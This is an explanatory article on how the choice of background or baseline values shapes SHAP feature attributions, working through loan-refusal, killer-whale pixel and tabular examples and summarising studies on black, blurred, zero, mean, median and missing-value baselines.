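# Choosing a background dataset for SHAP when a feature has no neutral value

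## Why does SHAP need a substitute value for an absent feature?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as a single measure that several earlier explanation methods approximate. A free software library has the same name.

SHAP explains a single prediction from a trained model, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a patient will die within a year. The model's inputs are called features, such as age, income or blood pressure in a table, or individual pixels in an image. SHAP gives each feature a number, called its attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction. The attribution is negative if the feature's value lowers the output. To calculate attributions, SHAP runs the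 model on altered inputs, without changing the model itself, and compares the outputs.

An attribution therefore describes only how the model's output changes when an input value changes. A large attribution for income, for example, is not evidence that a pay rise would make the borrower more likely to repay.

### Dividing the credit

SHAP's rule for dividing credit comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to split a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of the others. In SHAP, the features are the employees and the model's output is the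 profit.

A coalition is a set of features that count as present while the rest count as absent. Its coalition value, written v(S) for a coalition S, is the model's output when only the features in S keep their real values. For a model with d features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The symbol φᵢ (phi) is the attribution. The sum Σ runs over every coalition S that leaves feature i out, including the empty coalition. |S| is the number of features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with feature i added. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By convention, 0! is 1. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the coalition, and the first is that change's weight in the average.

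In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) interpret the weight as a probability. If the features are switched on one at a time in a random order, the weight of S is the chance that exactly the members of S come before feature i. With two features, each comes first half the time, so both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition with one other feature, and 1/3 for the coalition with both. A feature's attribution is therefore the average change it makes when it is switched on, over all possible orders.

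This reading also explains why the attributions have a fixed total. In any one order, each step starts from the output where the previous step ended, so the changes add up to the whole distance from the empty coalition to the full one. The average over all orders has the same total:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = v(all features) − v(no features)

The coalition value is the prediction when every feature is present and the base value when none is. The base value is the model's average output over the records used to fill in absent features. The attributions sum to the prediction minus the base value. If a model predicts a 30% risk of default for a borrower and the base value is 12%, SHAP divides the difference of 18 percentage points among the features but does not explain the 12% base value.

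Much of the method's appeal comes from Shapley's proof that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must sum to the total. Two players who add the same amount to every coalition must receive equal shares, and a player who never adds anything must receive nothing. When two games are summed, each player's share must equal the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

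However, the uniqueness proof takes the coalition values as given, and a predictive model does not come with any. Someone has to choose what the model outputs when some of its inputs are absent. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared several ways of choosing and found that they give very different attributions for the same prediction. In their view, this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless for model explanation. The formula is unique only once the coalition values are chosen, and people who accept all four of the proof's conditions can still disagree about those values.

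### Why nobody can simply leave a feature out

A trained model takes a fixed list of inputs. A rule that compares debt with 40% of income cannot run without a debt figure, and most neural networks and statistical models also need a value for every input. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers 26 explanation methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it, and each has to define what removal means. Some set the feature to zero, while others paint pixels gray, blur part of an image or draw replacement values from data. A developer can train a model to accept missing inputs, but that does not help someone explaining a model already in use.

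The most literal way to treat a feature as absent is to train a new model without it. Lundberg and Lee describe an older technique for linear models, Shapley regression values, that works this way. The analyst trains a separate model on every subset of the features, then compares the prediction of a model that has feature i with that of a model that lacks it. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Šikonja applied the idea to single predictions in 2009. In later work, Štrumbelj and Kononenko dropped the retraining and queried one fixed model instead.

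One reason not to retrain the model for every coalition is the amount of computation. Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so d features form 2^d coalitions, each of which needs its own model. Ten features require 1,024 models, and twenty require 1,048,576. Chen and colleagues point out a second problem, which would remain even if training were instant. The separately trained models are imperfect in their own ways and have no tie to the original, so comparing them hardly explains it. Suppose a lender refused an applicant using a model that takes both debt and missed payments as inputs. The applicant wants an explanation of that model, but a second model trained only on missed payments may give them more weight to make up for the absent debt figure.

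Running time has become less of an obstacle to computing conditional Shapley values for small tables. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a whole training table as part of its input and predicts new rows in one pass, with no further training. For each coalition, they had TabPFN predict the original model's output from the present features alone. It was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons, and in the rest it was nearly as accurate as the best method and ran in a fraction of the time.

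Their procedure keeps the original model as its target, unlike retraining on real outcomes. It still has to cover every coalition, so they kept to tables with few features (eight in their simulation, hence 256 coalitions). It estimates the model's expected output given only the present features, which depends on how features vary together in the data as well as on the model.

### Filling the gap from a reference

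The more common solution is to replace the absent values with other values and run the original model on the complete input. According to the SHAP library's documentation, most models cannot handle arbitrary missing data when they make a prediction, so the library simulates a missing feature with values from other records.

A reference is one complete input that supplies those values. A composite record joins the present features of the explained record to the reference's values for the absent ones. If x is the explained record, r the reference and f the model, the coalition value is

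v(S) = f(x on the features in S, r on all other features)

When S is empty, the composite record is the reference, so the base value is f(r). When S holds every feature, the composite record is x and the coalition value is the prediction f(x). The attributions therefore sum to f(x) − f(r). In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) build more elaborate versions from this single-reference calculation, including the usual average over many references. A reference used for every explanation, such as an all-black image or a row of column means, is called a baseline.

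Substituting a value for an absent feature lets SHAP run the existing model instead of training a new one without that feature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gives the main advantage of a single reference as needing only one model evaluation per coalition, and the main drawback as sensitivity to the choice of reference. The number of evaluations can be small. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts the data on a refused loan applicant into six blocks and treats each block as one player, so an exact calculation takes 2^6 = 64 evaluations per reference.

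The number of coalitions doubles with every added player, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Sarpong and Commey set the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, software uses shortcuts specific to certain kinds of model or samples some of the coalitions. For d features, the general-purpose explainer in the SHAP library re-evaluates the model 2d + 2,048 times by default. With 30 features, that is 2,108 evaluations instead of more than a billion. Sampling adds error to the attributions, but the reference still determines which comparison they estimate.

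### One refusal, two references

For example, a lender might use a model with two features: debt as a percentage of income, and the number of missed payments. The model outputs 1 (refusal) if debt exceeds 40% of income and the applicant has missed at least one payment. Otherwise it outputs 0 (approval). An applicant with debt at 50% of income and one missed payment is refused and asks why.

The lender has four past records to compare with. Written as (debt, missed payments), they are A (20%, 0), B (20%, 1), C (50%, 0) and D (50%, 1). The model outputs 1 for D and 0 for the others. Two features form four coalitions, so the full calculation against A or B fits in a few lines.

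| Present features | Composite record with A | Output | Composite record with B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (20%, 0) | 0 | (20%, 1) | 0 |
| Debt | (50%, 0) | 0 | (50%, 1) | 1 |
| Missed payments | (20%, 1) | 0 | (20%, 1) | 0 |
| Both | (50%, 1) | 1 | (50%, 1) | 1 |

Both weights in the formula are 1/2. Against A, the attributions are:

- Debt: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5
- Missed payments: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

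Record A has low debt and a clean history. Neither of the applicant's values would cause a refusal on its own, so the output changes from 0 to 1 only when the second feature is added. Each feature is added second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

Against B, the same formula gives:

- Debt: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1
- Missed payments: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

The person in record B also has a missed payment but got the loan. The applicant differs from this person only in debt, so SHAP attributes the whole difference between their predictions to debt.

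The attributions sum to 1 in both cases, because the prediction is 1 and the base value is 0. The model, the applicant and the refusal are also the same, but one explanation attributes 0.5 each to debt and the missed payment, while the other attributes the full 1 to debt.

Sarpong and Commey give an even simpler example, a model that multiplies two numbers, with both inputs equal to 1. Against the reference (0, 0), each input receives 1/2. Against (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. They calculate the second pair using Integrated Gradients, a related method that follows the model's slope from reference to input, but the Shapley formula gives the same result. They consider both results valid answers to different comparison questions.

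That seems right for the loan as well. "Why was I refused, when someone with low debt and no missed payments was accepted?" is a different question from "Why was I refused, when someone with the same payment history was accepted?" The choice of reference determines which question the formula answers, and the formula gives no basis for preferring either. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (October 2026) makes this point about its own method, which compares refused applicants with applicants who passed. It considers two policies for picking the passing applicants, and neither follows from Shapley's rule.

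### When the applicant matches the reference

The part that the reference plays is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Switching feature i from its reference value rᵢ to its real value xᵢ changes this output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whichever other features are present. Every change in the Shapley average is the same number, so the average is that number too:

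φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its reference value, wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Lundberg and Lee give this formula with the feature's average as rᵢ. They give the constant b as the base value, but the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output only if the base value is the output at the reference, b + w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d.

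Suppose the lender instead used a linear risk score equal to 0.02 times the debt percentage plus 0.3 times the number of missed payments. The applicant scores 1.3. Against A, which scores 0.4, the attributions are 0.02 × (50 − 20) = 0.6 for debt and 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3 for missed payments. Against B, which scores 0.7, they are 0.6 for debt and 0 for missed payments. Debt has the same attribution in both cases because A and B have the same debt.

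For the refusal rule, changing only the reference's missed payments moved the attribution of debt from 0.5 to 1. In a linear model, a feature's attribution depends on its own reference value but not on those of other features. When features interact, as they do in a rule that joins conditions with "and", one feature's reference value can also change another's attribution.

Missed payments received zero against B under both models. Whenever xᵢ equals rᵢ, feature i receives zero under any model, because adding it to a coalition leaves the composite record unchanged. The output therefore stays the same, and every term in the Shapley sum is zero. Against C, which has the applicant's debt, debt gets 0 and missed payments get the full 1. Against D, which matches the applicant on both features, the outputs are the same and both features get 0.

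A feature can have an attribution of zero even when the decision depended on it. Against B, the missed payment has an attribution of 0 because the comparison holds it constant. Yet the applicant would have got the loan without it, since the model outputs 0 for (50%, 0). A feature can also have an attribution of zero when its value differs from the reference value. Against a reference of (45%, 1), the applicant's debt of 50% has an attribution of 0 because both figures exceed 40%.

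Sundararajan and Najmi apply the rule that a feature receives no credit when its value matches the reference. Someone denied a loan may have little interest in hearing about their age, which they cannot change. If the lender picks a reference that matches the applicant on age and other fixed traits, all the credit goes to things the applicant can change, such as finishing high school. The same reference would be a poor choice for an auditor who wanted to know whether the model penalizes older applicants, because age would receive zero credit however heavily the model relied on it.

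## Is a blank image a neutral baseline?

For some images, a blank image seems an obvious baseline. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with light strokes on a black background. A pixel value of zero means no ink at that spot, so an image of zeros contains no digit, and replacing a pixel with zero erases any ink there.

ModelOriented's R package kernelshap fills in absent features from a background dataset, typically of 50 to 500 rows. But if the data have a natural "off" value, as MNIST digits do, the background can also be a single row with every feature set to that value, according to the package's manual.

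Researchers often use a blank image as the baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) did this for MNIST in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which introduced DeepLIFT, a fast attribution method that also measures credit against a reference. They used all zeros because zero is the background of the images. Their general advice was to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" DNA sequences have no blank letter, so for those they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence.

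A blank baseline can also save computation. *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses one to explain a digit classifier, dividing the image into an 8-by-8 grid of blocks. The 64 blocks form more than 10^19 coalitions, but the method finds the exact attributions within 34 seconds because many coalitions have the same value. The baseline contributes to this because every block without ink matches it, so including or excluding that block doesn't change the image.

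### Extending the idea to photographs

When Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, they argued for using a black image as the baseline for photographs. They wanted the baseline to score near zero, so that the attributions would add up to roughly the input's whole score. They also wanted it to contain no signal, which a low score doesn't guarantee. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the model's score for "elephant" was zero, but traces of the altered photograph could then show up in the attributions. In their view, a black image meets both conditions, since it "signifies the absence of objects". They acknowledged that random noise contains no objects either, but thought black might show edges more cleanly.

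There is also a mathematical argument for zero. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through simple functions, layer after layer. If there are no constants and every function maps zero to zero, an input of zeros produces an output of exactly zero for every class. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the output is often near zero even with the constants. They call zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" choice.

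That argument is about zeros, which do not always mean black. Developers who train models on photographs often subtract the average color from every pixel first, so an input of zeros to these models is a uniform image of the average color.

A near-zero score for one class also doesn't establish that an image is neutral. A classifier with 1,000 classes typically divides a total probability of 1 among them. If it assigns almost none of that to "elephant" for a black image, the rest must go to other classes, and one of them may get a high probability.

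Cui and Fan (2026) defend the black image as a baseline in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They compare it to the ground, which people use as the reference for a car's speed, usually without saying so. They argue that people and models both understand an image through its pixel values, and that those values implicitly start from zero. They concede that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, and they use these outputs as the starting point of the explanation.

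Attributions measured from a black image have the correct total, but this is true of any other reference too. Zero is also a less natural starting point for brightness than for ink. Someone could store the same photographs as negatives, with zero for white, and by Cui and Fan's argument the default image for a model trained on them would be white.

### Black objects and black baselines

A feature gets no credit when its value matches the baseline, so a black pixel always has an attribution of zero against a black baseline, even if it is part of the object that the model recognizes.

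For example, take a toy model that recognizes killer whales from two pixels, one on the animal's black back and one on the white patch behind its eye. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model's output is (1 − a) × b, where a is the brightness of the pixel on the back and b that of the pixel on the patch. For a photograph of a killer whale, a is 0, b is 1 and the output is 1. The Shapley formula gives these attributions against three plain baselines:

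| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of the black pixel | Attribution of the white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-gray (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Both pixels are equally necessary to the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend a baseline with an output of zero. Black and white baselines both meet this condition, but they lead to opposite explanations. A mid-gray baseline divides the credit evenly here, but it would give none to an elephant's mid-gray pixels.

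Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, demonstrated the problem on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by an average slope of the network's output, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution. The network correctly recognized a killer whale, but the attributions against a black baseline did not highlight the black parts of the animal. With a baseline of another color, pixels of that color received no attribution. Erion and colleagues (2019) had raised the same objection to constant baselines in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* and proposed averaging over baselines drawn from a dataset.

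Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee then compared five alternatives, each with a different assumption about what it means for a pixel to be absent.

| Baseline | Substitute for an absent pixel | Assumption | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distant image | Black or white, whichever is further from the real value | Absence is the largest possible change | The baseline reveals a lot about the original image |
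| Blurred image | A weighted average of the pixel and its neighbors | Losing detail means losing information | Smooth areas barely change, so they get little credit |
| Uniform noise | A random value from the whole range | Every value is equally likely | Some substitutes match the real pixel by chance |
| Gaussian noise | The real value plus random noise | Each pixel varies independently around its real value | Neighboring pixels in real images vary together |
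| Training images | The same pixel in other photographs | Absent pixels follow the distribution of the training data | The results need more samples to settle |

Averaging over many random draws reduces the effect of chance matches, but someone still has to choose which distribution to draw from.

They tested the baselines but did not name a best one. In one test, they removed the pixels with the highest attributions from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measured how quickly the score for the true class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, so the result may depend on whether the test and the explanation use the same substitute for removed pixels. In another test, they removed a box around the center of each attribution map, and all the baselines did about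 equally well, only slightly better than random maps.

### Dark pixels in the CIFAR-10 experiment

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, measured how a black baseline affects the attributions of dark pixels. They trained a neural network to classify small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and it reached 75.56% accuracy. They explained its predictions with a fast approximation of SHAP, first using a single all-black image as the baseline and then using 1,000 random training images. They then grouped the pixels by brightness and added up the attributions in each group, ignoring their signs.

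Dark pixels were common, but they received little of the credit when the baseline was a black image and a large amount when it was the training images. Chen, Lundberg and Lee found the same bias against dark pixels with Integrated Gradients and with IME, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, so their approximation did not cause it.

The experiment had no correct answer for comparison, so it does not establish how much credit the black pixels should have received. Chen, Lundberg and Lee judged by eye that these pixels were important and called the second set of attributions more sensible on that basis. The killer whale example is a stronger argument against the black baseline because it depends only on arithmetic.

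### Removing information without creating a strange image

A gray or blurred baseline avoids the problem with black pixels, but it may still affect the model's output in unexpected ways. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ask that a baseline remove the information in the pixels it replaces and that the altered image still resemble the training images. Both properties matter for SHAP because most coalitions produce a composite of the photograph and the baseline. If the composite is unlike anything in the training data, the change in the model's output may reflect the strangeness of the image as well as the loss of the pixels.

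They tested 11 baselines on ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier. The baselines included black, a random color, the average color, random noise and shuffled pixels. They measured lost information by how far the network's class scores fell as the baseline replaced more of the image. They measured strangeness by how far the network's internal representation of the altered image was from its nearest neighbor among ordinary images.

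None of these baselines had both properties. The more information a baseline removed, the stranger the resulting images were. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images containing only a baseline, it confidently assigned most of them to some class. An image that looks empty to a person can therefore contain what the model treats as evidence for a class.

Realistic substitutes from an image generator did not solve the problem either. Suppose a network recognizes huskies by the snow around them. The generator fills a gap in the snowy scene with more snow, so the evidence stays in the picture.

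Picard and colleagues mainly studied tests that rank attribution methods, not SHAP's own attributions. In the Deletion test, a researcher replaces pixels with the baseline, starting with those that have the highest attributions. A method does well if the model's score falls quickly. The team compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking depended heavily on the baseline. Someone who wanted a particular method to do well could pick a baseline that favored it.

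They proved that the choice matters even for linear models. Suppose the output is 3a + b, where pixel a has a brightness of 0.1 and pixel b has a brightness of 0.9. Replacing a with black lowers the output by 0.3, while replacing b lowers it by 0.9, so b seems more important. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, the output rises by an average of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so a seems more important. The rankings differ because the effect of black depends on a pixel's weight times its brightness, while the effect of added noise depends only on the weight.

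The Insertion test instead starts from the baseline alone and restores the pixels with the highest attributions first. A method does well if the score rises quickly. The rankings were steadier in this test, but 80% of the score came from images that were very unlike the training data.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method that assigns credit to geometric parts of an image, had an Insertion score of 0.875 with mid-gray as the substitute and 0.882 with each image's average color. The score fell to 0.786 with black, mainly because of strange composites in a set of satellite images. The drop is a reason to avoid black for those images, but it does not prove that the gray explanations are correct, because it partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

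Picard and colleagues also designed their own baseline. For each network, they searched for an image that produced as little activity as possible in the layer just before the output. This baseline better balanced removing information with staying close to the training data. The images varied greatly across nine networks, and they concluded that no single image can be free of information for every model.

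### When blank can stand for absent

A blank value is a fair substitute if it means absence in the data and the question is about what is present. A black baseline works for finding which pen strokes led a model to classify a digit as a four, but not for explaining why the model classified it as a four rather than a nine, because that depends on where ink is missing.

*Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* quotes the SHAP library's description of its digit example, in which the blank middle of a zero and the gap at the top of a four are important to the predictions. With a black image as the background, both would have an attribution of zero. SHAP's *Front Page DeepExplainer MNIST Example* uses 100 random training digits as the background. Some of them have ink where the four has its gap, so replacing that ink with the gap changes the model's input, and the gap can receive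 a nonzero attribution.

Photographs with the background cut out are a similar case. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) trained networks to predict the time of day from pictures of plants in which every background pixel is zero. Setting a leaf pixel to zero turns it into background, which is a reasonable way to remove part of the plant. But the spaces between the leaves are already zero, so a black baseline would give them no credit even if the network used the plant's outline to predict the time. For Integrated Gradients, they chose a blurred baseline.

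Measurements on a grid can look like images, but zero does not mean the same thing for every quantity. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural networks that model physical systems. Its heat data average close to zero, so a baseline of zeros is almost the same as a baseline of means. Density and permeability cannot be zero in these systems, and for these it recommends a mean. On the two problems tested, choosing zeros or means made no meaningful difference to how faithful the explanations were. However, each baseline had its own explainer and reference values, so this does not show that the two baselines lead to the same attributions.

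Developers can also train a model to treat blank areas as missing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes methods that retrain or fine-tune a model on masked inputs, and others that design the model to tolerate missing inputs. For an ordinary photograph and a model not prepared in these ways, a black baseline is only a convention, but it can still be useful for comparing explanations that share it.

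## Can zero, the mean or the median serve as a neutral value in a table?

An analyst can fill in absent features from one fixed row, though a table has no equivalent of a blank image. The most common choice is a constant, often zero or the feature's mean or median, according to *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods. Some models also accept a code for missing values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* cautions that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. Each of these choices describes a particular kind of record.

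### Zero

Zero means something different in each column. Zero missed payments is the best possible record, an age of zero means a newborn, and a living person can't have a blood pressure of zero. A row of zeros combines these values in one imaginary person.

The meaning of zero also depends on how the feature is encoded. If a table holds the year of birth instead of the age, zero no longer stands for a newborn. If it holds regions numbered from 0 to 3, zero is one of the regions. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) argue that a zero baseline makes attributions meaningless for such a feature. Strictly, the attributions still mean something, because they compare every record with one from region 0, but few people would want that comparison.

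In the loan example, a zero baseline also prevents any applicant's debt from counting in their favor, because debt cannot be negative. The linear risk score is 0.02 times the debt percentage plus 0.3 times the number of missed payments. An applicant with debt at 10% of income has less debt than any of the lender's four past records. Against zero, the attribution of debt is 0.02 × (10 − 0) = 0.2, so the debt appears to raise the risk. Against the average debt of 35%, the attribution is 0.02 × (10 − 35) = −0.5.

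In a physical system, a zero can even change the problem. One model in *OperatorSHAP* predicts how a fluid seeps through a porous material from a map of its permeability. Setting a cell's permeability to zero makes the cell impermeable, so "removing" it puts an obstacle in the fluid's way. *OperatorSHAP* recommends using a mean here and near boundaries where a zero would violate the physical conditions.

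The choice of baseline greatly changed the explanation. In one example, the attributions against zero were concentrated in the cells around the explained point, which control the flow into it, while those against the sample's own mean permeability were spread across the whole map. Across the test samples, the median correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.24 on the finest grid, and −0.02 in a second problem, about diffusion. *OperatorSHAP* therefore advises researchers to report the baseline together with the attributions. Sarpong and Commey similarly consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if researchers fail to state which one they used, or if they present their attributions as the only correct ones.

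### The mean and the median

A "zero baseline" is sometimes a mean under another name. Developers often standardize numerical features before training a neural network:

standardized value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

A standardized value is zero exactly when the original value equals the mean, so a row of zeros describes someone of average age and blood pressure, not someone whose age and blood pressure are zero. *BEExAI* uses zero for neural networks because it tends to produce an output near zero, but a reader still needs to know how the developer scaled the data to tell what kind of person the row describes.

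The mean can also be far from most people's values. Suppose five past borrowers earn $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $390,000. Their mean income is $100,000 and their median is $30,000. An applicant who earns $60,000 is below the mean but above the median. If a linear model predicts lower risk for higher incomes, SHAP will show this applicant's income as raising their predicted risk when the baseline is the mean and lowering it when the baseline is the median.

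The median is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean, and Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, consider it more meaningful than zero for tabular data. However, the median is often zero, as it is for investment income when most people in the table have none.

Neither the mean nor the median works well for categories. The mean of a yes/no column is the share of yes answers, such as 0.3 if 30% of borrowers own a home, and no borrower has that value. For a feature with more than two categories, developers often create one column per category and put a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Suppose 40% of borrowers rent, 35% own their home and 25% live with family. The possible baselines are:

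| Baseline | Rents | Owns | Lives with family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most common category | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row describes a possible borrower. The mean row still gives a meaningful output in a linear model, which is the average of the model's outputs for the three groups, weighted by their size. A decision tree typically splits each column at 0.5. None of the mean row's three values is above 0.5, so the tree treats the row as a borrower with no housing status.

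When Hameed and colleagues overwrite a categorical feature in their tests, they use its most common category so that the value stays valid. They also add up the attributions of a feature's separate columns before ranking the feature. But the most common category is not neutral either. If renting is the baseline, housing gets an attribution of zero for everyone who rents, even if the model penalizes renters.

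### A code for missing values

A model that accepts blanks learned how to respond to them from the training records that had them, and those records may have had something else in common. A blank may therefore not be neutral, although it seems a more literal way to treat a feature as absent than zero, the mean or the median.

Suppose one column gives the number of months since an applicant last missed a payment. It is blank for people who have never missed one, so the model learns to treat a blank as a good sign. In the income column, a blank may be a bad sign, because most blanks may come from people who declined to answer and later defaulted more often than others. Using a row of blanks as the background would compare the applicant with someone who has never missed a payment but whose missing income counts against them. If a column had no blanks in training, the model's response to one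 depends on a default setting in the software.

SHAP also has to leave out many features at once, and all of them for the empty coalition. A model whose training records have one or two blanks was probably never trained on an entirely blank application.

Developers sometimes remove missing-value codes before training. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* used home-equity loan data with special codes for missing or invalid values, and handled them by dropping some features and records and filling in other values. This prevents a model from mistaking a code for an ordinary number, but the model also never learns to treat the code as "unknown".

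### The average record is not average for the model

Running the model once on the average of the background records is faster than running it on every record and averaging the outputs, but it generally gives a different base value.

The mean of the lender's four past records is 35% debt and half a missed payment. The refusal rule outputs 1 only when debt is above 40% and at least one payment was missed, so its output for the mean record is 0. One of the four real records meets both conditions, so the average output is 0.25. The feature contributions to a refusal therefore add up to 1 when measured from the mean record and 0.75 when measured from the average output. No single record can have an output of 0.25, because the rule's output is always 0 or 1.

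For a linear model, the average prediction equals the prediction for the mean record. The linear risk scores for the four records are 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, which average 0.85. The score for the mean record is also 0.02 × 35 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Two simple models show where the gap comes from:

- If the output is x², the average output minus the output at the mean is the variance of x, which measures how widely its values are spread.
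- If the output is x × y, the gap is the covariance of x and y, which measures how far they rise and fall together.

A gap can therefore arise when the model responds to a feature along a curve, or when it combines features that vary together.

The average prediction can differ greatly from the prediction for an average patient, even in a simple model. Logistic regression calculates a linear score s and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a score of −4, a risk of 1.8%, and the other half have a score of 0, a risk of 50%. The average risk is about 26%, but a patient with average features has a score of −2 and a risk of only 12%. The gap disappears if the analyst explains the score instead of the probability, because the score is linear in the features.

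### How the choice affects real explanations

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, compared several substitutes for absent features in a model that predicts house prices in King County, Washington. For each of 500 random pairs of homes, they divided the difference in floor area's attribution by the difference in floor area. The average was about $95 per square foot with a zero baseline and $149 with a mean baseline, although individual pairs varied widely.

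In a linear model, the two figures would be identical, because subtracting one home's attribution from the other's cancels the reference value and leaves only the model's weight for floor area. The difference must therefore come from curves or interactions in the model. One possible reason is that a baseline of zeros sets the quality grade to zero, and an extra square foot may add less to the predicted price of such a house. We can't tell from the experiment which figure is better, since nobody knows the correct attribution.

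Haug and colleagues had earlier compared baselines on five tabular datasets. They called a baseline static if it is the same for every explained record and dynamic if it changes from record to record. They also called it stochastic if it involves chance and deterministic otherwise. A row of zeros, means or medians is static and deterministic. A random sample of training records is static but stochastic, and the row furthest from the explained record is dynamic but deterministic.

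Haug and colleagues tested six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods, including two versions of SHAP. The datasets covered sensor-measured physical activity, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam, and defendants' risk of reoffending. As in the Deletion test for images, they replaced the features with the highest attributions, here with random noise, and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds.

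No baseline was best in every case. A constant, a blurred version of the record, the record with added noise, and a sample of training records often did well. Random values from each feature's whole range and the most distant record often did little or no better than a random ranking. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well.

These results provide little evidence about using zero for raw ages or blood pressures, because Haug and colleagues standardized the continuous features, so zero was the mean of those columns. The test also checks only whether the highest-ranked features matter to the model, so a baseline can pass it even if the attributions are irrelevant to the user's question.

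Hameed and colleagues also objected that Haug and colleagues used samples of only ten training records, took some baselines from image research, and overwrote features in only one way. In their own experiments, Hameed and colleagues varied the baseline and the overwriting method separately, but they did not include zero among the baselines, so their preference for the median over zero rests on argument rather than a direct comparison.

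*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* also tested how people respond to the explanations. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases and judged whether each explanation was clear. The zero baseline did best in a test that removed the highest-ranked features, but the odds that participants rated its explanations as clear were 43% lower than average. The mean baseline did not significantly affect clarity. It raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% compared with no explanation, but participants' decisions were no more accurate.

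### Deriving the values from the model

If the data don't supply a neutral value, the model might. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, give the example of a model that adds four numbers. With a row of zeros as the background, the attributions for the input (1, 2, 3, 4) are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is what each number contributes to the sum.

They then used 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10 as the background. The base value was 20.36 and the attributions were −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. These are also correct. Each is the input's value minus its average in the sample, about 5, and together they account for the difference between 20.36 and the model's output of 10. But they make the model harder to understand, because each number raises the sum yet gets a negative attribution.

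The row of zeros worked because Geada and colleagues knew that the model was a sum, and adding zero doesn't change a sum. They point out that nobody can make such an informed choice when the effect of leaving out a feature is unknown. If the model multiplied the four numbers instead, the neutral value would be 1. With a background of zeros, the output would stay at 0 until all four features were present, so SHAP would divide the output of 24 equally and give each feature an attribution of 6, whatever its value.

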